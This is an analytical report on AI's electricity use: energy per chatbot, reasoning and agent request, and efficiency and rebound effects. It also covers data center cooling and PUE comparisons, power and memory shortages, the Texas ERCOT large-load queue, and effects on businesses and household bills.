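ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA reports that major AI providers' active users tripled in a year while their revenue rose fivefold. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two thirds. This fits a move toward heavier and more expensive uses, though higher prices could explain some of the increase.

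Ordinary chatbot requests use little electricity. In 2025 figures cited by the IEA, Google puts the median text request to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours and OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT request at 0.34. Ostrovsky's estimate is higher, around 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The IEA calculates that even at 1 watt-hour each, 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year. That is less than 4% of what Gartner estimates AI-optimized servers used in 2025.

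Reasoning models and agents use far more electricity than simple requests because a reasoning model writes long intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent calls the model repeatedly. The IEA estimates how much electricity GPUs use for one request of each kind.

| Request | GPU electricity (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Text answer from a medium-sized model | 0.05 |
| Text answer from a large model | 0.31 |
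| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 |
| Agent without reasoning | 1.14 |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 |

All the rows except the second use the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the thousandfold range between 0.05 and 50 comes from how people use the model. The text figures come from a standard test of openly available models, and commercial services probably run such models more efficiently. The IEA produced the agent figures by scaling up the text results, assuming four to six model calls per task, and treats them as order-of-magnitude estimates. One video clip takes hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

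A billion agent requests a day at 50 watt-hours each would use 18 TWh a year in GPUs alone, five times as much as 10 billion chat requests a day at 1 watt-hour each. Agents can also run with nobody waiting for the result, so the hours people spend at a screen no longer limit how much AI they use.

### Why efficiency hasn't reduced the total

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold reduction for its text requests in the 12 months to May 2025. Better chips account for a small part of this, since their work per watt improves by 30–40% a year and would take about eight years to increase tenfold.

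Software has contributed more than hardware. The IEA cites Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with the hardware gain, that makes roughly 3.8-fold a year. Reaching tenfold a year takes further savings, such as processing many users' requests together, storing results for reuse, calculating with less precise numbers, and sending simple requests to small models. Some of these savings come from removing earlier waste, so the tenfold yearly gain may not last.

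Efficiency gains do not lower the rated power of servers already in place. Software that halves the energy per request lets the same server answer twice as many requests, so the server still draws about as much power if there are enough requests to fill it. Efficiency reduces electricity use only if operators leave servers idle, switch them off or buy fewer.

Efficiency gains have so far increased AI's total electricity use, because cheaper AI attracts more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity rose 9.5-fold over 2024 and 2025, even though more efficient hardware gave it nearly twice as much computing per watt. Its computing capacity rose about 17-fold over the same period.

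By the same arithmetic, if energy per task falls tenfold in 2026 and electricity use still rises by the 84% Gartner forecasts, the amount of AI work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty, must rise about 18-fold. If the number of users triples, each would be getting about six times as much work done. Such an increase is much more plausible for programmers and companies who have agents working for hours than for people typing questions into a chatbot.

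### What would reverse the rise

Electricity use by AI servers would level off if efficiency improved as fast as the workload grew. That could happen if agents proved less useful than companies expect, or if customers settled for small models. The IEA thinks operators could already save a lot of energy by matching model size to the task, but finds that competition and users' expectations favor more powerful models than most tasks need. Even in its High Efficiency Case, total data center electricity use rises 79% between 2025 and 2030.

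A loss of investor confidence could stop the growth sooner by cutting purchases, but electricity consumption wouldn't fall much at first. Most AI servers are less than two years old, and Smith and colleagues assume that they last five, so few would be retired before the end of the decade. Electricity use would also fall proportionally less than demand for computing. Under the IEA's rule, if servers that now average 60% of rated power did half as much work, their draw would fall only to about 48% of rated power, a reduction of one fifth, unless operators switched some of them off.

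## Cooling and other infrastructure

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Gartner counts this electricity in a third segment, "cooling and other infrastructure", which it expects to grow 22.6% in 2026, to 195 TWh. It expects total consumption to grow faster, by 26.4%, so its table shows the segment's share falling from 35.6% to 34.5%, contrary to reports that cooling takes a growing share of data center electricity.

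The figures below follow from Gartner's table, with 2024 calculated from its growth rates.

| Cooling and other infrastructure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 144 | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| Share of all data center electricity | 37.2% | 35.6% | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| TWh for each TWh that servers use | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

### What the segment contains

The segment covers everything except servers. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers use around 60% of a modern data center's electricity, storage systems about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% at efficient sites run by the largest cloud companies to more than 30% at less efficient enterprise data centers. The rest goes to lighting, offices and losses in power equipment.

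If storage and networking use a tenth of the world's data center electricity, they account for about 57 of the 195 TWh in 2026. That leaves about 138 TWh, a quarter of the world total, for cooling, power losses and everything else that isn't computing equipment.

PUE counts storage and networking as IT equipment rather than overhead, so their electricity must be added to the server figure before comparing Gartner's numbers with PUE. For 2025, dividing total consumption by server electricity alone gives 447 ÷ 288 = 1.55, which looks like an ordinary industry PUE. If storage and networking used a tenth of the total, the ratio would be 447 ÷ 333, or about 1.34. If they used a twentieth, it would be 1.44. Because the IEA gives their shares as "up to" figures, a tenth is close to the maximum for a typical site, though AI clusters may need more networking than that.

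### How the implied PUE compares with surveys

The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, has surveyed them about PUE since 2007. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence et al., 2026) reports an average of 1.52. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 and has changed little since. Operators made the cheap improvements early, such as separating hot and cold air and running rooms warmer. Further progress comes mostly from new buildings, and old ones stay open because demand is strong and equipment is expensive. More than a quarter of respondents work in data centers over 15 years old.

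That average gives a small server room the same weight as a huge campus. Suppose nine sites each have 1 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.6, and a tenth has 50 MW and a PUE of 1.2. Their PUEs average 1.56, but together the sites draw 74.4 MW to run 59 MW of equipment, a PUE of 1.26. Weighting by size in this way is the right method for comparison with Gartner's world totals. In the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), it lowers the survey average to 1.36.

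| What the figure covers | PUE |
|---|---|
| Average site in the 2026 Uptime survey | 1.52 |
| Respondents' largest sites | 1.45 |
| World average for 2025, IEA | 1.38 |
| Uptime survey, weighted by size | 1.36 |
| Gartner's 2025 figures, with a tenth for storage and networking | 1.34 |
| Many recently built data centers | 1.3 or lower |
| US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, Smith and colleagues | 1.145 |
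| Google's data centers in 2025 | 1.09 |

Gartner's implied figure is close to the two best comparisons, the IEA's and the weighted survey's. This mildly supports the assumption that a tenth of the electricity goes to storage and networking. If the share were a twentieth, Gartner would be assuming considerably more overhead than operators report.

Google's figure comes from its *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, which says the company uses 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. That comparison uses the 2025 survey's unweighted average of 1.54. Against the weighted average of 1.36, the difference is 75%. The savings are still large because Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). At a PUE of 1.09, about 3.5 TWh of that was overhead. The same computing equipment at 1.36 would have needed nearly 14 TWh of overhead.

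Large cloud companies control both their servers and their buildings, so they can choose servers that tolerate heat and design the cooling around them. A landlord with many tenants lacks this advantage. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 analysis on Jonathan Koomey's website, finds that operators with this control tend to have lower PUEs. Amazon Web Services, one of the best performers in the comparison, paid for the research, which was fully independent according to the paper.

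### How heat leaves a server

In an air-cooled data center, fans inside each server blow cool air over metal fins attached to the chips. The warm air flows to air handlers, where coils of cold water absorb its heat. That water goes to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that uses a compressor to move the heat into a second, warmer loop, which releases it outdoors. In cool weather, operators can bypass the chiller and cool with outside air instead, a method called free cooling. The fans and pumps still use electricity, but the compressor, usually the largest consumer in the cooling system, is off.

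Direct-to-chip liquid cooling uses coolant instead of air to remove heat from the processors. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for coolant, sits on each processor. The coolant carries the heat to a distribution unit, which passes it to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as the industry standard for dense AI racks. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, but it is expensive and hard to fit into existing halls. Even with cold plates, some parts of the server usually need air cooling.

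Operators use liquid because water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air per degree of warming. Removing 130 kW from a current Nvidia rack would take about 7 cubic meters of air per second, or about 2 liters of water per second, if either warmed by 15 °C. Fan power also rises with the cube of fan speed, so doubling the airflow through a rack takes about eight times the power.

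Traditional air-cooled racks draw 7 to 10 kW, according to Ko and colleagues. Most data centers have no racks dense enough to require a change from air cooling. In the Uptime survey, only 24% of operators have any racks of 30 kW or more, up from 19% a year earlier. The IEA (2026) expects many sites to keep traditional designs or combine them with an area set aside for AI.

Liquid cooling can also save electricity because the liquid doesn't have to be very cold. A cold plate draws heat from a chip so effectively that water at 30 or even 45 °C can keep the chip within its temperature limits. Water that leaves the rack hotter than the outside air can shed its heat without a compressor, even in summer.

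Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, calculated how warm the supply water must be for free cooling to work almost all year. They simulated cooling systems with weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. With cooling equipment that evaporates water, a supply temperature of 33 °C allowed free cooling at least 99.5% of the time in every city except Abu Dhabi. With dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, the threshold was 49 °C. Abu Dhabi needed one degree more in each case. Nvidia has indicated that its Rubin systems may accept water at up to 45 °C, which would be warm enough for free cooling with dry coolers on 77% of the world's land area.

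### What liquid cooling saves

In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) measured two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, one cooled by air and the other by cold plates on its processors.

| Power drawn by the whole server | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across eight AI training jobs | 6.2 kW | 5.2 kW | 16% less |
| Stress test at full load | 8.16 kW | 6.99 kW | 14% less |
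| Idle | 2.17 kW | 1.78 kW | 18% less |

The liquid-cooled server used an average of 980 watts less than the air-cooled one during training. Only 148 watts of that saving came from the GPUs, which ran cooler. Much of the rest probably came from the fans, since the liquid-cooled server had four instead of eight. Some may have come from the CPU rather than the cooling, because the air-cooled server had a different model with more cores. The saving ranged from 85 to about 1,500 watts depending on the job. The liquid-cooled server did 17% more computing in the stress test but only about 0.3% more in the real training jobs, so the stress test result is a poor guide to everyday use.

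These measurements exclude chillers and pumps. Both servers relied on water chilled to 20 °C, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of warm water. One of the researchers works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment. A saving of around 15% per server is plausible for this hardware, but two machines are a small sample.

Latif and colleagues also point out a flaw in PUE. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so removing them can make PUE worse. If the air-cooled server averages 6.2 kW and the building adds 1.86 kW of overhead, PUE is 1.30. Switching to liquid cooling reduces the server's draw to 5.2 kW. If the overhead stays the same, total use falls by 12%, but PUE rises to 1.36. This saving would appear under AI-optimized servers in Gartner's table, not infrastructure, if Gartner counts server fans with the servers.

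Simulations of whole buildings suggest larger savings. Ko and colleagues modeled a mid-sized data center and found that warm-water cooling lowered its PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and its total energy use by 37.9%. The change in PUE alone would save only about 13%. The remaining savings imply that the computing equipment used 29% less electricity, nearly twice the reduction that Latif and colleagues measured. The 37.9% is therefore a poor guide to the savings from changing the cooling alone.

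Zhang and colleagues compared the cooling equipment separately and found that, at typical temperatures of 30 °C for water and 25 °C for air, liquid cooling used 25–56% less energy than air cooling, depending on the climate and the equipment. Their air-cooled system already used free cooling when the weather allowed, so the comparison is fairer than one with an old server room. They estimate that the best current systems could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 if the backup power equipment loses 1% of the electricity passing through it. In their published settings for a warm-water system, Ko and colleagues use a 6% loss, which helps explain their higher PUE.

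### When warmer water costs electricity

Warmer water saves cooling energy but makes chips hotter, and hotter chips leak more current. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect from measurements of GPUs training a model. With evaporative cooling, the water temperature that minimized total electricity use was 31 °C in Hong Kong but only 21 °C in San Francisco. San Francisco's air is cool enough for free cooling most of the year, so warmer water saves less electricity there than the hotter servers add. An operator who minimized PUE would choose warmer water and use more electricity overall.

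Ko and colleagues' simulation leaves this effect out because it assumes that processors' power draw depends only on their workload. The omission probably makes cooling water at 45 °C, the warmest standard class, look somewhat better than it is. Future chips and cold plates may reduce this effect.

Operators can also save electricity by evaporating water for cooling. Evaporation removes a lot of heat, so a cooling tower can reach lower temperatures than a dry cooler, and the chiller runs less often. Google says it will keep using water in some places for this reason, even though its water use will rise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaporative systems use 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, while dry coolers use none.

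Warm-water cooling can remove most of this trade-off. Across the climates and water temperatures that Zhang and colleagues modeled, dry cooling had the lower PUE in 76% of cases, usually by a small margin. Once the water is warm enough for dry coolers to work without a chiller, their fans can run slowly, while an evaporative system still has to run its spray pumps. Evaporative cooling still has the lower PUE where operators want cooler water in hot, dry places, but these places are often short of water. Operators can also compromise by spraying only on warmer days. In the model, spraying only when the outside air was at least 20 °C cut median water use by 70%.

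### Overhead that keeps pace, or overhead that falls

If a tenth of consumption is assigned to storage and networking, Gartner's figures imply a PUE of 1.34 in 2025, 1.32 in 2026 and 1.33 in 2027, so overhead grows almost as fast as computing. The IEA instead expects the world average PUE to keep falling as cooling technology and management improve, to 1.29 in 2030 and 1.21 in 2035. It estimates that the improvement since 2024 will save around 90 TWh in 2030. If more computing moves from company server rooms to large, efficient sites, the average could reach 1.13 by 2035.

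The Gartner and IEA figures are still close in 2027, when a steady decline would put the IEA's at about 1.34. But the flat trend in Gartner's numbers is odd given what operators are adding. AI-optimized servers account for 83 TWh of the 88 TWh increase in server electricity use in 2027, and most of them should go into new buildings. Yet infrastructure electricity use rises by 48 TWh, or 0.55 TWh for each additional TWh used by servers, slightly more than the average for all existing sites. The ratio for the previous year's additions was only 0.44.

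Under the same assumption about storage and networking, the computing equipment added in 2027 has a PUE of about 1.34, well above Smith and colleagues' figure of 1.145 for US AI facilities in 2024. Networking for AI servers may explain part of the difference, as may new sites in hot regions, which need more cooling, and half-empty buildings, which run inefficiently. Gartner may also be applying a nearly fixed ratio to its server forecast.

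Overhead at AI sites seems more likely to fall than Gartner's 2027 figures suggest. The world average will probably fall slowly, though, because operators are keeping their old buildings. The Uptime Institute also expects only gradual improvement, although its size-weighted average has fallen faster than its simple average since at least 2024. New AI sites could also lose less power in delivery. The IEA describes them moving from 400-volt alternating current to 800-volt direct current, which removes some of the conversion steps that lose electricity as heat. This is unlikely to change the 2027 total much because some of the equipment is still at an early commercial stage.

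If infrastructure used a quarter less electricity in 2027 than the 243 TWh Gartner forecasts, the saving would be about 61 TWh, equal to nearly 7 GW running all year. That is slightly more than the gap between AI-optimized and conventional servers, since Gartner expects the AI-optimized ones to use 58 TWh more. But better cooling can't reduce the electricity that storage and network equipment use. If those take 70 TWh of the infrastructure total, the remaining overhead would have to fall by 35% to save as much, which would bring the world's PUE down to about 1.21, a level the IEA doesn't expect until 2035.

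Efficient new buildings alone could deliver about half of the saving of roughly 61 TWh. If all the computing equipment added in 2026 and 2027 ran at a PUE of 1.145, overhead in 2027 would be about 30 TWh lower than Gartner's figures imply. Saving the other 31 TWh would require improving or closing older data centers within a year.

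## Whether power supply limits the shift, and what that means for data center users

Gartner believes a lack of power already limits AI capacity. More efficient cooling leaves more of the limited supply for servers. In June 2026 Gartner warned that grids won't be able to supply all the data centers companies want to build by 2030, when it expects data center consumption to exceed 1,200 TWh. It expects the shortage to affect everyone who uses data centers.

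Gartner's 1,200 TWh is a forecast of how much electricity data centers will consume, so that much must be supplied. The shortage must therefore be in the additional electricity companies would use if they could get it, and Gartner doesn't say how much that is. Tom's Hardware and TechRadar describe 1,200 TWh as the point at which supply stops meeting demand, but Gartner names no such threshold.

The world can generate this much electricity. The IEA expects data centers to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Using Gartner's total instead of the IEA's, the share would be about 14%. The strain is local because data centers cluster. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports projections by EPRI, a US power research institute, that data centers could use 41–59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030,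 up from 25% now.

### What is scarce, and who needs it

Gartner's announcement names power as the constraint, while the IEA describes several shortages that are constraints at the same time. A data center takes only one or two years to build, so any of the waits in this table can delay one.

| What is scarce | How long the wait or shortage lasts | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | until at least late 2027 | makers of AI servers |
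| Transformers | two to three years | grids and new data centers |
| Gas turbines | about five years | power companies and sites that generate their own power |
| Grid connections | five to ten years in many places | large new sites of any kind |

If memory is the tightest limit, growth in AI servers slows first, because accelerators need high-bandwidth memory. Conventional servers are also affected, because a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so manufacturers that switch to it make less of the ordinary kind. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. A new memory factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

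A power shortage affects tenants more directly, because any server can use the same electricity. A current Nvidia rack uses 130 kW, as much as 13 to 19 traditional racks. A landlord with a spare megawatt can rent it to an AI company or an insurer, and the AI company can usually pay more.

The IEA estimates that capacity for a 130 kW rack, including the computing equipment, costs $5.2 to $6.5 million, or more than $1 million a year over five years. If the rack draws 60% of its rated power at an efficient site, its electricity costs about $47,000 a year at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and about $156,000 at $200 per MWh. More than tripling the electricity price therefore adds only 8–10% to the total yearly cost of the rack, far less than an AI company would lose by leaving the equipment idle.

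Most conventional servers already have power, which gives them one advantage in a shortage. Gartner expects AI-optimized servers to account for nearly all of the growth in server electricity use in 2027, so a freeze on new power connections would mainly affect AI. The freeze would probably come too late to stop AI-optimized servers from overtaking conventional ones in electricity use that year, because on Gartner's numbers the AI servers running by the end of 2026 are already enough to do so. If the lower estimate based on chip sales is right, however, overtaking conventional servers depends on growth in 2027, and a power shortage could delay it until 2028.

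Local opposition also stops projects. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports more than 75 blocked projects worth $130 billion in the first months of 2026. At the IEA's prices, $130 billion would pay for about 3 GW of AI data centers including equipment, or considerably more if the figure covers only the buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction, so opposition has not stopped the build-out. TechRadar gives no source for its statement that nearly half of the data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation.

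The November 2026 midterm elections may have made building harder. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, wrote that voters had "tightened the squeeze" on power and that big technology companies were turning to their own gas plants. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, was less worried, saying in Howland (2026), *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, that the elections had made the outlook for data centers clearer.

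### Gartner's 40% prediction

In November 2024 Gartner predicted that power shortages would leave 40% of existing AI data centers "operationally constrained" by 2027. Bob Johnson, the analyst behind the prediction, expected these shortages to limit the growth of new data centers from 2026.

He was broadly right about new data centers. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned US data centers intend to generate power on their own side of the electricity meter, mostly from gas, according to E&E News. Few developers would take on that work if the grid could connect them promptly. Linglan Wang's remark in June that power now constrains AI capacity also supports his view, though she works for the firm that made the prediction.

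Gartner's 40% figure is much harder to judge because it refers to existing sites, and Gartner didn't define "operationally constrained". The term clearly covers data centers that can't switch on servers they have already bought, but it may also cover those that run normally and can't expand, in which case the share could be far higher. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use only around half of their connection capacity. This suggests that few existing sites have run out completely, although part of the unused capacity is backup that data centers can't draw on for normal use.

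Gartner didn't update the 40% figure in its June 2026 announcement or say how many sites it now considers constrained. It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year. The prediction looks sound as a warning about new construction, but there is no good evidence for the 40% figure.

### The queue in Texas

Texas has the best public record of how many large customers want power. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, keeps a queue of connection requests from big electricity users, or "large loads". The first three totals below come from the IEA. The others come from *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) and *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026).

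| Date | Requests (GW) | Multiple of the record peak at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | over 230 | 2.7 |
| June 2026 | 438 | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | 474 | 5.2 |

Demand reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, up from the previous record of 85.5 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Actual peak demand rose by less than 7% in three years while the queue multiplied.

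Part of the growth came from a change in the count. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiles ERCOT's status reports, shows the total jumping by 172 GW in March 2026, when ERCOT added 137 new submissions worth about 140 GW at once. According to the same reports, the large loads ERCOT had approved to draw power totaled 9.0 GW that month, and those it observed operating totaled 3.9 GW, less than 1% of the queue.

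Companies could not build everything in the queue. Customers have requested 474 GW, and if they used half of that capacity on average, they would consume about 2,080 TWh a year, half of the electricity the United States used in 2025. Almost 90% of the requests come from data centers. If all of those data centers served AI, filling them would take more than a decade of the world's AI server production at the rate that current memory production allows.

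Developers have good reasons to request more power than they need. A developer that hasn't chosen a site may apply in several places and build in only one, but each application appears in the queue. Operators also request extra capacity for expansion, because they fill their buildings gradually and may not be able to get more power later. Other developers have no tenant and are betting that they will find one once they have power. Howland quotes Burke as saying that speculation had inflated queues across the country, "especially in ERCOT". Burke's company, Vistra, sells electricity and would gain from high expectations of demand, which makes his doubts more credible.

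Texas is trying to separate real projects from the rest. In June 2026 state regulators approved a process called Batch Zero, which assesses many projects together instead of one at a time. It applies to loads of 75 megawatts or more. Developers had to submit technical studies by July 10, and ERCOT then sorted projects into three groups. "Base load" projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. ERCOT still has to work out how much power the grid can supply to "studied load" projects, and it excludes the third group from the batch (ERCOT, 2026).

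This removed most of the power requested from Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas. By the end of September, data centers had requested 293 GW and industrial customers had requested another 19 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies. Oncor submitted only 45 GW to Batch Zero, about 14% of the total. ERCOT classified 24 GW of that as base load, including 10 GW already connected, and 21 GW as studied load. If the same share of the whole Texas queue remained, it would still total 68 GW, three quarters of the state's record peak.

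The process then stalled when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT on August 3 to audit all data centers before approving their connections (Soos, 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) told clients that ERCOT had issued conditional classifications on September 3. ERCOT aims to file its audit report on December 10, according to Utility Dive.

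Projects that pass the audit will still have to wait for a transmission plan. When regulators approved Batch Zero, ERCOT expected to finish the plan for the batch in fall 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Projects that need new power lines will therefore add almost nothing to electricity use in 2027, but the audit could greatly change the total for 2030.

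ERCOT's forecasts are another reason for the audit. In April, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 368 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW from large loads, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. If Texas built power plants for that forecast and most of the data centers never came, other customers could be left paying for the plants.

### How much electricity US data centers use

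Tom's Hardware puts US data center electricity use in 2026 at 204 TWh, including 68 TWh for AI data centers, but names no source. The 204 TWh figure probably comes from Gartner. In November 2025 Gartner estimated that data centers used 4% of US electricity that year. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* gives the official US total as 4,195 TWh, so 4% is about 168 TWh. Growth from 168 to 204 TWh would be 21%, which is plausible given Gartner's figure of 26% growth worldwide.

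The 68 TWh figure may be mislabeled, and it more likely covers servers alone than whole AI data centers, cooling included. It is a third of the US data center total, close to the 31% that AI-optimized servers account for in Gartner's worldwide forecast. If it covered whole AI data centers, the United States would have 36% of the world's data center electricity use but only about a quarter of its AI electricity use. That is hard to believe, because the largest AI companies do most of their building there.

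Other estimates of US consumption are all higher, even for 2025. The American Public Power Association gives 224 TWh, in a series that matches the IEA's figures for 2024 and 2030. The International Data Center Authority puts it at 256 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. McCarthy (2026) reports an Energy Institute estimate of nearly 313 TWh, and S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh, more than twice the 168 TWh implied by Gartner's share. Some estimates may include cryptocurrency mining or small server rooms that others leave out.

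These estimates differ so much that 204 TWh is a weak basis for planning. Forecasts of the trend agree more closely. Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026) reports that Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5–15%. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects 9–17%, up from 4–5% today.

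Growth rates can exaggerate the gap between data center demand and grid supply. Arshad reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that data center demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%. At those rates, US data center demand would grow by 43 TWh in a year (19% of 224 TWh) and the grid by 84 TWh (2% of 4,195 TWh). The grid's increase would be about twice as large, but homes, factories and electric cars also need part of it, and the new supply may not be where data centers need it.

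### Companies with ordinary workloads

For a company that runs payroll, databases and websites on conventional servers, the AI boom has probably added more to the price of servers than to the electricity bill. By IDC's figures, the average non-accelerated server costs about $3,260 more than it did a year earlier, or around $650 a year over five years.

The average conventional server uses about 4.3 MWh a year, including overhead at a typical site, which costs $260 at $60 per MWh. Electricity would have to rise by about $150 per MWh to add as much to the company's costs as higher server prices do. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of server makers' price increases, because buyers are also choosing larger machines, which use more electricity. Still, the memory shortage is the more immediate problem for this company.

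Many companies rent space in a shared data center, where landlords usually charge by the kilowatt. A tenant with a long contract keeps its power, so a shortage doesn't affect it until renewal unless the landlord can pass on higher electricity costs sooner. A company that needs more space in a crowded market such as northern Virginia may have to wait, pay more or go elsewhere. Ordinary workloads are often easier to move than a large AI cluster because they need much less power. A company looking for 200 kW can use spare power in an older building that can't power or cool AI racks.

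Cloud providers decide how to divide their power between AI and ordinary servers, and their customers see the result indirectly, as higher prices or limits on what they can rent in a popular region. Johnson expected providers to pass on higher electricity costs, mainly to companies that sell AI products.

### On-site gas, batteries and flexible connections

Operators that can't wait for the grid can generate their own power. The IEA counts more than 100 GW of planned gas-fired capacity for data centers, nearly all of it in the United States, but expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030. Satellite images of 50 GW of these projects show that work had not begun on 75% of the capacity in February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier.

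On-site power is expensive partly because turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site needs spares. Suppose a 1 GW data center has ten 100 MW turbines that fail independently, each available 95% of the time. All ten would be available only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). With 14 turbines, at least ten would be available for all but about four hours a year. That is about as reliable as the weaker grids in rich countries, and batteries and backup generators can cover the remaining hours. The IEA concludes that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. A break in the gas pipeline could still stop all the turbines at once.

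The operator has to pay for the extra turbines even though they sit idle most of the time. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power costs $180 to $220 per MWh if turbines are available only 85% of the time, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana. An AI company may still accept that price to start a year earlier. But the wait for turbines is five years, so many projects wouldn't start earlier, which is the main reason to doubt that on-site gas will replace the grid.

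Data centers are only partly responsible for the wait. US customers ordered roughly 54 GW of turbines in 2025, about 10% of it to power data centers directly. Another 24 GW was ordered for states with large or fast-growing data center demand, where utilities may have been preparing to meet that demand. Customers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the world's orders, mostly for reasons unrelated to data centers.

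Some operators use gas turbines until they can connect to the grid. One site in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of turbines and scaled them back when it got a 150 MW grid connection, along with 150 MW of batteries. Batteries also absorb the sudden swings in power demand from AI training. The IEA cites a block of servers whose demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A 30 MW turbine of the kind these sites use can raise its output by about 15 MW in a minute, so it could cover almost none of that increase in time. The IEA expects data centers to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

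A flexible connection may be the cheapest option. The operator gets power sooner and in return agrees to use less when the grid is short of power. Grid companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so a customer that cuts its use in those hours may need no new lines. A site that gave up half its capacity for 100 hours a year would lose less than 0.6% of the electricity it could have used.

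AI training suits this arrangement because operators can pause a job and resume it later. A hospital's records system or a chatbot can't stop for an hour, but batteries or generators can keep them running during the cuts. Companies renting space in a building with such a connection should find out whose servers lose power first and what backup the landlord has.

### Household bills

Whether a data center raises its neighbors' bills depends mostly on whether the grid has enough spare capacity to serve it and, if not, who pays for more. Power plants and lines cost about the same however much they are used, and these fixed costs usually make up 40–60% of the cost of an electricity system. In the hypothetical example below, every customer pays the same amount per MWh toward these costs.

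| Case | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $500 million | 10 TWh | $50 |
| It uses spare capacity | $500 million | 12 TWh | $42 |
| It needs $200 million a year of new equipment | $700 million | 12 TWh | $58 |
| It needs that equipment but uses half as much electricity as planned | $700 million | 11 TWh | $64 |

The last case is the most worrying because many developers ask for more power than they use. Regulators can protect households by charging the data center for the new equipment even if the equipment goes unused. Higher demand can also raise bills in ways the table leaves out, for example when expensive power plants run more often.

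Evidence so far is mixed on whether growth in electricity demand raises prices. The IEA found only a weak link between changes in demand and retail prices from 2019 to 2024, and US states with more growth in demand generally didn't see larger price rises. But state averages can hide price changes near a cluster of data centers. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* finds that US prices roughly followed inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster in 2025. It attributes the faster rise to a range of regional causes, not growth in demand alone.

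The clearest evidence that data centers raise electricity costs comes from PJM, the grid operator whose area includes Virginia and Ohio. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and customers cover those payments. Prices hit the regulatory cap in successive auctions, and PJM's independent market monitor named expected data center demand as a key cause. A speaker from Ohio at an S&P Global webinar said bills there were rising and that the monitor attributed "a lot of that" to data centers. Delays in connecting new power plants and changes to the auction rules also raised prices.

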